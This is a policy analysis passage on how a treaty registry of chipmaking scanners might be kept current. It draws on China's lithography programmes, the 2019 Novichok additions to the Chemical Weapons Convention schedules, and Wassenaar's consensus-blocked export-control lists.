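The list also affected what inspectors could find. In 2012 the board pointed out that they couldn't analyse unlisted toxic chemicals without sending samples to outside laboratories, which it called a weakness in detecting the re-emergence of chemical weapons. Inspectors who checked fabs against a list of scanners might similarly overlook unlisted machines. A scanner registry would also lack the convention's fallback unless the treaty had a catch-all clause. Without one, a state that kept quiet about an unlisted scanner would break no rule, so a long wait for solid evidence would do more harm.

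### China's scanners as a test of warning time

China's attempt to build its own scanners gives some idea of how much warning an expert body would get. Most of the evidence about it so far comes from journalists citing anonymous sources.

The EUV case is more secretive. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a prototype EUV machine that filled nearly a whole factory floor in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project said former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. It generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

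The team finished the prototype in early 2025, and it ran for most of a year before the public heard of it. That April, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a commercial machine, but a registry would ideally have listed the prototype by the time he spoke.

A rumour circulating at the time described something else. In March 2025, Li's *China's EUV breakthrough* relayed reports from two technology sites that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, was testing an EUV system in Dongguan, with trial production due in the third quarter of that year and a rollout in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, no primary source ever confirmed this. The real prototype was in the neighbouring city, so an expert panel would have missed it whether it correctly dismissed the rumour or followed it to Dongguan.

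Official confirmation came about ten months after the Reuters report. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV lithography, but gave no date, according to iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

Outsiders had less time to assess the immersion DUV programme. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. *SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit* (Ma, 2025) repeated the story in China's state press and attributed it to the newspaper. Ten months later, on 27 July 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported that an unnamed state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion machines and expected to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027.

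Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a story The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The story's single unnamed source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest scanner maker. The source also said the machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's.

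Later reports differ on dates and numbers. Reuters and The Information expected deliveries during 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five machines had been delivered by 30 July. In September the Financial Times put Yuliangsheng's target at twelve machines by the end of the year, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*. Yuliangsheng and Aishengna share an address in Shanghai, so the two figures may include some of the same machines.

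Even the higher figure is far below the 131 immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2025, but a few machines could still matter for AI chips. Five machines could process over 100,000 wafers of 7 nm-class chips a year if they ran at the exposure rate that Fedasiuk and Torres assume for an ASML scanner. The first Chinese machines will presumably run more slowly, stop more often and spoil more wafers, so the true figure would be much lower.

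Ten months' warning would be too short if each new manufacturer's machine needed its own list entry, because revising a list can be slow. The new chemical entries came 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning. An entry based on wavelength and aperture would already cover the Chinese machine. It is unclear whether the American clause would cover it, because none of these reports gives the machine's overlay.

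### Whether the July reports overtook the mid-2030s forecast

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The production reports that appeared a month later concern a different milestone from the forecast, although ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented them as an embarrassment for the forecasters.

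The forecast estimates when Chinese immersion machines capable of 7 nm production and Chinese EUV machines capable of 5 nm will enter large-scale commercial use. It uses ASML's history as a guide in two ways. The industry method measures how long the world took to get from its first efforts to commercial production, then adds that period to the date China's efforts began. The product method matches China's latest machine to an old ASML one and adds the time ASML took from there.

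| Machine in large-scale use | Industry method | Product method |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV at 7 nm | 2002 + 30 = 2032, or 2011 + 27 = 2038 | 2025 + 8 = 2033, or 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| EUV at 5 nm | 2015 + 23 = 2038, or 2021 + 23 = 2044 | 2025 + 12 = 2037, or 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

For example, the product method treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 immersion DUV prototype as roughly equal to ASML's 2007 machines. ASML shipped a scanner capable of 7 nm eight years after 2007, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production eleven years after 2007. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033 and 2036. The results cluster around 2035.

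The July reports concern a small number of 28 nm machines. The forecast already mentioned a target of mass-producing 28 nm machines "as early as 2027", so five in 2026 would be slightly ahead of that target and would be little evidence about 7 nm at scale. In a note quoted by The Straits Times, JP Morgan analysts similarly distinguished a handful of tools from tools fit for high-volume manufacturing, where yield, overlay, throughput and reliability matter.

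According to Techzine's summary of the September Financial Times report, SMIC is still only testing the use of multi-patterning on its 28 nm test machine to make chips at the 7 nm level. If SMIC were doing this in volume by 2028, the forecast would have been at least four years too slow.

UBS expects China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion scanners in two to five years, or 2028 to 2031, but not to have a viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The bank places China at about the stage ASML had reached in 2004, three years further back than the AI Futures Project does, yet forecasts an earlier date. The dates may differ partly because the milestones do, since high-volume manufacturing of immersion scanners doesn't require them to work at 7 nm.

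A forecast based on one company's history could easily be wrong, and this one is meant as a base rate to adjust. China knows which approaches worked for ASML, has hired its former engineers and can buy old machines to take apart. But China's suppliers are less experienced. Chinese firms make less than 1% of the light-sensitive resists for the two main kinds of DUV, and Chinese chipmakers have preferred ASML machines whenever they could get them. The forecast can't be checked until the 2030s, and even then people may disagree about whether it was right, because it doesn't put a number on "large-scale".

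The AI Futures Project also advises readers to pay little attention to announcements about single machines and to watch whether fabs use them on real wafers. That is sensible for predicting chip output, but machines would need to be declared to a registry much sooner, because its purpose is to record them before they change the balance. Its drafters would have to decide when a scanner starts to count under the treaty. If a machine counted from the day it first produced light, China's EUV prototype would have been due for declaration in early 2025. If it counted from its first working chips, the date would be 2028 or 2030, and if it counted from commercial use, the late 2030s or beyond. The earliest of these makes the most sense for a registry, though some declared machines would never work.

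### How an expert body would test a claim

Most claims about new machines are incomplete or exaggerated, and a technical body is useful because it sorts through them. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source with a stated output of more than 15 watts, but didn't switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that all the figures come from the company. The stated output can't yet be compared with the roughly 10 watts of ASML's 2007 test equipment, because ASML measured its light after the optics had collected it, while Langdao seems to have measured at the plasma, before any losses. Somebody would first have to establish where Langdao made its measurement. The light source is also only one part of a scanner.

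Experts who spoke to Jo (2026) for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* suggested motives for such publicity. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought that China might be trying to persuade the United States and its allies that export restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Ahn recalled that China had drawn attention some years earlier by claiming to have a 193 nm scanner, and said he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

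Expert bodies would be wrong to dismiss everything from such sources, though. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that SMEE's tools had sold mostly for packaging finished chips and had failed to break into the more demanding work of printing circuits. In November, according to Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, SMEE showed a model of a dry scanner at a Shanghai trade fair. The company claimed that several units had been running for long periods on the production lines of leading Chinese chipmakers and had processed more than 10 million wafers. Global Times is a state newspaper and the figures are SMEE's own. Either the company was exaggerating or careful analysts using public sources had missed machines in daily production. Further reading could not settle the question, but an inspector could by visiting one of those fabs for a day.

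In Salisbury the OPCW had physical samples and a network of laboratories to analyse them independently. For a scanner, the nearest equivalent to such a sample is a wafer. Finished chips are less useful, because a fab might have printed the same pattern on an ASML machine. A body without access to the machine or its wafers would have to weigh anonymous testimony, and under the OPCW board's 2012 standard it would have found the December 2025 report insufficient. The body could instead use a low standard of evidence for opening an inquiry and a higher one for changing the list. It could then ask a state about a reported machine without deciding whether the report was true.

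### Toolmakers as witnesses

The people best able to judge a new scanner mostly work for ASML, its suppliers or its customers. ASML sold 98.7% of immersion scanners in 2024 and Nikon the rest, according to figures that the AI Futures Project cites. ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which know from daily use how the machines perform, all invested in ASML to keep EUV development going.

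ASML has mixed interests in what goes on the list. China accounted for roughly 16% of its net sales in the first half of 2026, so it has a reason to prefer narrow entries that don't cover its older scanners. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP that is critical of the industry, found that the toolmakers had kept supplying China with "highly capable" equipment that the rules didn't label as advanced. ASML would have less reason to protect a Chinese rival's machines and might want them on the list. Its comments on how far behind China is also affect its share price, which fell 8% on the day of The Information's report.

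A panel that excluded ASML's people on these grounds would lose most of the available knowledge. The Montreal Protocol admits industry experts, requires them to disclose their interests and leaves governments to draft the controls. That is more likely to work where companies compete, because the maker of one substitute can challenge another maker's claims. In lithography, almost nobody outside ASML could challenge its claims. Retired engineers, university groups and specialists from Nikon and Canon could fill some of the gap, and Chinese engineers would know things about their own machines that nobody else did. The Netherlands, ASML's home state, also chairs the Wassenaar Experts Group. A chair can't add an entry to the control list alone, but the other parties to a scanner treaty might well ask the Netherlands to let another country chair its expert group.

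Companies can help in a more limited way by tracing parts. Yuliangsheng's machines reportedly contain Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. People in the industry suggested that the lenses could have come through China's second-hand market (TrendForce, 2026). If the lenses are genuine, records at Zeiss or ASML might show which older scanners they came from. An expert body could ask for those records without relying on the companies' opinion of the Chinese machine. This method would stop working as China replaced the foreign parts. Huawei is already funding suppliers to do this and helping them get their machines into fabs, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026).

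### What a state could withhold

The Shenzhen project shows how much a government can conceal. Recruits received identity cards in false names and had to use them at work, and Huawei kept its semiconductor teams isolated from one another, according to Reuters. Intermediary companies sometimes hid who was buying parts. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations.

Some traces were still public. Corporate records show that two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, almost three years before the press named it. A team under Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. A research institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography specialists, and auction sites in China listed old ASML equipment as late as October 2025. A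 panel that followed such records could have inferred that China had a large programme, but not that a particular machine was running in a particular building. A state that knew the panel was watching could also cut off some of these sources, for instance by keeping patents secret.

A state that did declare its machine could still hold back the information the registry needed to classify it. Outsiders can't determine a scanner's overlay, throughput or uptime from a photograph, and the maker of a domestic scanner has no foreign customers to complain about errors in the specification sheet. The state could also call a production scanner a research tool, or refuse to answer questions, arguing that the answers would help ASML.

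Inspectors could check overlay directly by having the machine print two layers on a test wafer and measuring how well they line up. The state might accept this test more readily than a request for design documents, because a test pattern shows how accurate the machine is without showing how it works.

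## Changing the chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but its parties did not change its lists of chemicals until November 2019. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* quotes Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, calling this "the first time in its history". The change followed the Salisbury attack, which Britain blamed on Russia, and Russia formally objected to the change. The episode is only one test of how far a single powerful state can delay a new listing.

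### The three schedules

The convention's three schedules of chemicals are in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. The criteria for placing a chemical in a schedule weigh its danger against its peaceful uses, and they also cover precursors, the ingredients that react to form a toxic chemical. Under Article VI of the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1993), a chemical's schedule determines how closely inspectors watch it.

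| Schedule | Main grounds for listing | Peaceful use | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past development or use as a weapon, or high risk because of toxicity, structure or a role in the last step of production | Little or none | Restrictions on making, holding and transferring it; systematic inspection and on-site instruments |
| 2 | Significant risk because of toxicity or importance in making listed chemicals | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Data monitoring and on-site verification |
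| 3 | Past use as a weapon, or a risk because of toxicity or importance in making listed chemicals | May include large commercial production | Data monitoring and on-site verification, under separate rules |

The parties only have to take these criteria "into account", so a chemical doesn't need to meet all of them. Governments can therefore disagree in good faith about whether it belongs on a schedule. The criteria are part of the annex, so the parties could change them by the same simplified procedure they use for the lists.

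A list of scanners would most resemble Schedule 3, since fabs use the machines mainly for ordinary commercial production. None of the draft AI treaties has criteria for adding a machine, so a state that opposed an addition could argue about the purpose of the list as well as the facts about the machine.

### The ban on chemicals that no schedule names

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule, unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, is on no schedule and factories use it in huge amounts, but an OPCW mission found that it was used as a weapon in Douma, Syria, in 2018.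 Syria and Russia dispute the finding.

The prohibition therefore still applies when a schedule is out of date. Poisoning someone with a Novichok agent violated the convention in 2018, when no schedule covered it, just as it did after the listing took effect in 2020. A state that had made such an agent as a weapon also had to declare and destroy it, whether or not it was listed.

Routine checking is weaker for unlisted chemicals. Article VI requires states to submit listed chemicals, and the facilities that handle them, to verification. A small laboratory that made an unlisted nerve agent and described the work as research on antidotes would have far less to report than if the agent were listed.

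The treaty partly closes this gap with a quantity test. Its definition of a chemical weapons production facility covers plants for Schedule 1 chemicals and for any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in that country. This helps against an industrial programme but not against a laboratory making a few grams, because the definition excludes plants with a capacity of less than a tonne.

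The general purpose criterion would be hard to copy in a chipmaking treaty. Almost nobody has a peaceful reason to keep a large stock of nerve agent, so the stock is good evidence of intent, but a fab with fifty scanners may be making processors for phones. The treaty could instead apply its general ban to the chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to this with its rule against running fabs that nobody can feasibly monitor. An unlisted scanner would then not have to be registered, but using it to make AI chips in a hidden fab would still break the treaty.

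### The procedure in Article XV

Paragraph 5 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* sets out the procedure for technical changes. Any party can propose a change by sending the Director-General the text and the information needed to judge it. The Director-General passes the proposal to all the parties and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences for the convention. Other governments can also submit information.

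The Executive Council, a body of 41 states that the parties elect for two-year terms, then examines the proposal. It has 90 days from receipt of the proposal, and the Director-General's evaluation takes up most of that time. The Council recommends adoption or rejection and explains its reasons. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, this decision needs the votes of two-thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

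Each party then has 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation to adopt or reject the proposal stands without a vote of the full membership. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members. Article XV doesn't require the objecting party to give a reason.

The Conference has to try for consensus. If delegates can't agree, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours while they keep trying, and after that two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The Director-General notifies the parties of the result, and the change takes effect for all of them 180 days later unless the Council or the Conference has chosen a different period. The procedure doesn't let any party opt out.

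Amending the articles is much harder. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties to vote for it and fails if even one votes against it. A single state can therefore block an amendment, though it can only delay a new schedule entry.

An uncontested change to the schedules takes 360 days if every step takes its full time, plus a few days to send notices. An objection adds the wait for the next Conference session, which can be almost a year, so a contested change can take about two years. The parties could shorten the wait by calling a special session, which must meet within 30 days of a request from the Council, or from a member with the support of a third of the membership. Article XV refers only to the "next session", which on a plain reading includes a special one.

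### From the first proposal to entry into force

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted their proposal on 16 October 2018, 226 days after the attack on Sergei Skripal. By then the agent had also killed Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) recount in *Updating the CWC* that she sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle in late June and died nine days later. Russia submitted a rival proposal six weeks after the Western one. The dates below come from the OPCW's published decisions on the Western proposal, its *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) for the Russian one, and later notices. The day counts below start at each proposal's submission.

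| Step | US, Canadian and Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 (day 59) | 29 January 2019 (day 61) |
| Council decision | 14 January 2019 (day 90), recommended | 25 February 2019 (day 88), not adopted |
| Objection | 9 April 2019 (day 175), by Russia | 9 April 2019 (day 131), by Burundi |
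| Conference adoption | 27 November 2019 (day 407) | 27 November 2019 (day 363), as modified |
| Notification | 10 December 2019 (day 420) | 10 December 2019 (day 376) |
| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 (day 600) | 7 June 2020 (day 556) |

The evaluations and the Council's decisions took almost all the time the treaty allows. (The Director-General's evaluation of the Russian proposal came on day 61 by this count, but the deadline runs from receipt, which may have been a day or so after submission.)

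The OPCW's *Recommendation for a Change to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the Council's support for the Western proposal. Russia let the recommendation through without agreeing to it. Canada's ambassador, Sabine Nölke, said that Russia "dissociated itself from consensus" but did not break it (The Moscow Times, *Chemical Weapons Agency Agrees to Ban Soviet-Era Nerve Agents*). TASS's *Russia refuses to associate itself with OPCW's decision on Novichok agents* reports that Russia's mission told reporters it had made "a number of serious critical remarks". At the same meeting, Russia's ambassador, A. V. Shulgin, called his country "an initiator of the work" of adding to the schedules (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*, 2019).

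The Russian proposal had five groups of chemicals. Many delegations were happy with four of them but doubted that the fifth met the criteria for Schedule 1, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a series of daily reports for a network of non-governmental groups. The OPCW's own technical staff shared this doubt. Britain backed the staff, and its experts had reached "very similar conclusions", according to Stewart (2019), in *Statement by Nicola Stewart, Deputy Permanent Representative of the United Kingdom*. The Secretariat had told the Council that it expected no significant increase in inspections and could meet any extra need from existing resources, according to opening remarks that the OPCW (2019) published, so cost was not the obstacle.

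On 25 February the Council voted the Russian proposal down. *UK, US join countries opposing Russia's plan to expand ban* (Young Journalists Club, 2019), an Iranian news report, gives the count as 20 against and 9 for, which needs better confirmation. If it is right, the vote exposed a gap in the procedure. The 9 votes were far short of the 28 needed to recommend adoption, but the 20 were too few to recommend rejection, and Article XV doesn't provide for a Council that recommends neither. Russia's mission to the OPCW (2019) wrote to the Secretariat after the meeting to set out its reading of the procedure. Burundi's objection then took the proposal to the Conference, as it would have done after a formal recommendation to reject. The Conference avoided the point in its later decision by referring only to "the outcome" of the Council's meeting.

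Russia objected to the Western proposal on the same day as Burundi's objection, five days before the 90 days ran out. Both proposals would now go to the same session, whether or not the two governments had coordinated. Canada's foreign ministry said it was "very alarmed by this Russian obstruction". Sanders-Zakre reported for the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, that Russia's foreign ministry suggested the parties consider the two proposals "as a package".

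The four governments consulted over the summer, with the Secretariat taking part. On 24 September Russia submitted a modified proposal without the fifth group. On 27 November the chair of the Conference put both proposals to the meeting together, and no delegation asked to speak. Both passed by consensus, according to the CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019).

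If Russia hadn't objected, the Western proposal would have won approval by mid-April 2019 and taken effect around 11 October, assuming the Director-General had notified the parties at once. The objection delayed the change by about eight months, mostly because of the 232-day wait for the annual session. A special session could have cut that wait to a few weeks, and the parties had held one in June 2018 on another subject.

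### What the parties added

The changes put four entries into Schedule 1, numbered 13 to 16 in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

Entries 13 and 14 are the two chemical families in the Western proposal. Each describes the core of a molecule and allows attached groups of different sizes, up to ten carbon atoms. Schedule 1 already contained such families, including the entry that covers sarin, and the annex covers every combination of the listed groups. A family entry can therefore cover a chemical that nobody has made yet, just as a scanner entry based on wavelength can cover a machine that nobody has built yet.

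Most of the Novichok agents in the Russian proposal fell inside those families, so the consolidated text gives them as examples under entries 13 and 14. Russia's own additions were entry 15, a single Novichok agent, and entry 16, two groups of carbamates, which are nerve agents of a different chemical type. The OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) includes 84 of the newly listed substances that states had declared.

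The parties added no precursors to the schedules, whereas the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, added 22 to its own list, according to slides by Costanzi (2020). Inspectors now had a new reason to ask governments about Novichok agents, but not about the materials for making them. Drafters of a scanner list would likewise have to decide whether to include lenses and light sources, which a state could import separately to build its own machine.

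The text that the Conference adopted called one family "phosphoramidic" fluorides, although the example beneath it was a "phosphonamidic" fluoride, which is a different kind of compound. The consolidated text that the Secretariat issued 26 days later has "phosphonamidic" in both places, apparently without another decision by the Conference or any objection. Governments might object if a similar correction added a scanner worth tens of millions of dollars to a list, so a treaty should state who can correct errors in its annex and how.

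### Why the compromise held

Both proposals covered the chemical used in Salisbury, so Russia had already accepted that it belonged on the schedule and was arguing about the rest. After September, the proposals no longer included any group that the technical staff thought unsuitable. The Conference also adopted both proposals at once, so neither side risked voting for the other's text and then losing its own.

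Russia gave up something it was unlikely to get, gained two entries of its own and could claim to have helped write the change. The Western governments gained consensus. They could probably have won a vote, but they had seen how divisive a vote could be. In June 2018 a special session had voted, over the opposition of Russia, Iran and Syria, to give the OPCW the power to identify who had used chemical weapons, and the parties were still arguing about it. After agreeing on the schedules in November 2019, they went straight on to fight over the budget for identifying those responsible.

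### Whether an objection can become a veto

The vote on that budget gives a rough idea of how many votes Russia could have gathered against a listing. McLeish's chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, records 106 votes in favour, 19 against and 17 abstentions on 29 November, two days after the schedule decisions. Excluding abstentions, 85% of the votes were in favour. Opponents would have needed 42 of the 125 votes to block the budget, more than twice as many as they had.

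A vote on the Western proposal would probably have gone even better for its supporters than the budget vote, because the budget divided the parties more sharply and no delegation had spoken against either schedule proposal in the general debate. In this case an objection could only delay the proposal, and Russia's diplomats could foresee that.

The Council is easier to block because every abstention counts against a proposal. In 2018 a budget vote there fell just short of two-thirds, according to CBW Events. In October 2019 the Council sent the 2020 budget to the Conference by 30 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. If three of the 30 had also abstained, the motion would have failed. A state that wanted to stop a listing would do better to persuade a few Council members to abstain than to look for opponents in the Conference. Even so, this might not be enough, because the Russian proposal reached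 the Conference after failing in the Council.

A state can object to a Council recommendation and send it to the Conference even if it has no seat on the Council. Russia can still do this, though it lost its seat in 2023. That was the first time the parties had voted it off, according to *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank hostile to the Russian government. The memo attributes the vote to rules that let large majorities overcome obstruction.

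The Article XV procedure for changing the schedules depends on having 193 parties, most of which have little at stake in any particular chemical. A scanner treaty might have only a dozen parties, several of which would make scanners, supply parts for them or depend on the chips. Five of the twelve could block a change, so a scanner-building state with four allies might be able to do that every time. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China can veto a change to the technical definitions, so a majority could not override their objections. If a treaty like that copied Article XV, the objection procedure would work in practice as a consensus rule.

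Outvoting a state also doesn't make it cooperate. Syria opposed the June 2018 decision, and in April 2019 it refused a visa to the coordinator of the team that the decision had created. If a country voted against listing a scanner and lost, its scanners would go on the registry, but inspectors would still need permission to see them. This is a good reason to prefer a compromise even when a vote would pass, and it probably explains why the Western governments spent the summer of 2019 negotiating.

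### Why the schedules went unchanged for 22 years

The lists may have gone so long without a first revision partly because they were good enough. The original drafters had written much of Schedule 1 as families of chemicals, so it already covered many that nobody had made, and the general ban applied to all chemical weapons, whether or not the schedules listed them.

Specialists knew that the schedules omitted the Novichok agents, but some governments preferred not to add them. Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*, a blog post, quotes the arms-control scholar Gregory Koblentz as saying that people feared "a Pandora's box" because listing the agents would force governments to regulate their ingredients. That could have burdened the chemical industry and given enemies hints about how to make the agents. The United States classified information about them for years. On this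 account, the omission was deliberate, and the reasons for it weren't foolish.

Proposing a change also had a direct drawback, because a proposal must include the text of the new entry, and a useful entry for a nerve agent makes the agent's structure public. Before March 2018, a government that proposed one would have revealed what it knew without any public event to justify doing so. Afterwards, much of that information was already public. The proposers still faced a rival text, an objection and a year of talks, but they could point to a death in Amesbury and to samples that independent laboratories had tested.

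The parties changed no schedule in the two decades before three governments submitted a text. A binding change then took effect in 600 days under the existing rules, despite a major power's objection. The burden of proposing a change therefore seems the best explanation for the long delay, with the general ban making it easy for governments to put the matter off. A single case can't prove this, though, and the attack might have led to a listing under almost any rules.

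The convention also provides for a special conference about every five years to review how the treaty is working, taking account of scientific developments. The parties held four between 2003 and 2018 without changing a schedule. The review conferences didn't have to go through the lists entry by entry, and the one in 2018 couldn't agree on a final report, mainly because of the dispute over naming the users of chemical weapons. A scanner treaty that relied on general reviews might also leave its list unchanged.

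A scanner entry would be easier to propose than a chemical entry in one respect, because a limit on wavelength or aperture doesn't reveal how to build the machine. A government that had learned of a foreign scanner from its spies could also propose broad wording without saying why. But suspicion about motives would be a bigger problem. If the United States or the Netherlands proposed an entry that mainly affected Chinese machines, China could plausibly reply that the purpose was to protect ASML. A proposal from an expert body would be harder to dismiss in that way, but under Article XV only a party can make one.

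### Gaps after 2020

The new entries were out of date within about ten weeks, when somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with another Novichok agent in August 2020. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing "Novichok" nerve agents under control* explains that the listed families contain a type of chemical branch called an amidine, while the agent used on Navalny apparently had a different one, a guanidine. Entry 15 names only one guanidine, so close relatives of that chemical stay off the list, just as a scanner entry that named one model would leave out similar models.

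The agent was still illegal under the general ban. Costanzi and Koblentz have recommended adding families with guanidine branches to the schedules, which would help inspectors and export-control officials. Costanzi has also called for a thorough assessment of the main precursors. Recommendations from researchers do not start the 60-, 90- and 180-day periods, which begin only when a government submits a text.

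## Changing the Wassenaar lists by consensus

The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 participating states change its export-control lists only when all of them agree, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a large majority outvote a state that objects to a new listing. Since 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to keep new chipmaking and quantum items off the Wassenaar lists. Other governments have responded by controlling such items on their own. The US Congress is close to passing a bill that would impose American controls on allied toolmakers if their governments don't adopt equivalent ones.

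### How the arrangement changes its lists

Thirty-three states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, according to *General Debate Statement* by its head of secretariat, Molnár (2026). It isn't a treaty, and it has no inspectors or penalties. Once the members agree on the lists, each one writes them into its own law and decides for itself which exports to license.

When ASML first tried to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, it needed a Dutch licence because the Wassenaar list covered the machine, but the arrangement didn't oblige the Netherlands to refuse one. The Dutch government stopped the sale in 2019 under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Washington couldn't simply block the sale itself because the machine contained too little American content, according to an opinion newsletter, amuse on X's *Strip the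 MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*.

Every EU country except Cyprus belongs to the arrangement, making up 26 of its 42 members. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Ukraine are also members, but China and Taiwan are not. The members can therefore coordinate what they sell to Chinese fabs, but they have no say over scanners that China builds for itself or sells abroad.

A government's proposal goes through the Experts Group to the plenary, which normally meets in December. If a delegation objects to a proposed threshold, the experts can adjust it. If a delegation doesn't want the item on the list at all, the proposal fails, and the sponsor can only try again the following year.

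Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's two-thirds rule, 28 of Wassenaar's 42 members could add an item, so the 26 EU members would need only two more votes. Wassenaar's consensus rule also makes it hard to deal with a member that blocks repeatedly. For example, a step like Russia's removal from the OPCW's Executive Council would presumably need Russia's own agreement at Wassenaar.

### What the members have agreed since 2022

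The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2022 plenary was its first since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and, because of the pandemic, its first since 2019. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) said that "work progressed" on updating the lists. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) said that members had updated them, and the chairs used the same sentence in 2024 and 2025. The weaker phrase in 2022 may only reflect drafting, but it would fit a year in which members agreed on few changes.

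The Wassenaar Arrangement reported that its December 2025 plenary revised the entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision equipment from the lists. The chair's statement doesn't mention any proposal that failed.

Most of the detail is visible in the EU list, which takes in the agreed changes about a year later. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes both those changes and the items that the EU added without the regimes' agreement:

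| Item | Agreed by an export-control regime? | Change in the EU list |
|---|---|---|
| Single-mode industrial lasers | Yes | Power threshold raised from 1 kW to 2 kW |
| Rechargeable battery cells | Yes | Threshold raised from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram |
| Underwater vision and lighting systems | Yes | Removed |
| Quantum computers | No | Added in 2025 |
| Chips with very high computing performance | No | Added in 2025, with a second band of data-centre chips in 2026 |
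| Tools for EUV resists and masks | No | Added in 2026 |

The agreed changes in the table all relax controls. National Law Review also gives two examples of a regime agreeing to tighten controls, one on machines that synthesise DNA and the other on an ingredient for chemical weapons, but both came from the Australia Group, which Russia doesn't belong to. This evidence suggests that Wassenaar members can still agree to trim and correct the lists, but mostly fail to agree on adding strategically important technology.

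Russia's reported vetoes are hard to document. The European Commission's white paper of January 2024 referred only to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) says that Russia has "consistently vetoed" additions since 2022. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes the failure of several additions to a Russian veto, but says the regimes still made incremental updates in 2025 and advanced their technical discussions. SIPRI's account fits the results of the December 2025 plenary better.

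Russia objected, but its motives are less clear. It was under Western sanctions throughout, so it had little reason to help Western governments coordinate controls that would also apply to its own purchases. It may also have wanted to show that excluding it had consequences. If either explanation is right, changing a proposal's technical wording wouldn't have won Russia's support.

South Korea was due to chair the next plenary in Vienna in December 2026. No outcome was public by early December.

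### National lists and the EU's own entries

Wassenaar listings are a minimum, and members can control more items. While the arrangement was deadlocked, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands each adopted a national list covering certain emerging technologies, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. These lists can differ in language, legal form and the items they cover, so an exporter could need a licence for a machine in one EU country but not in another.

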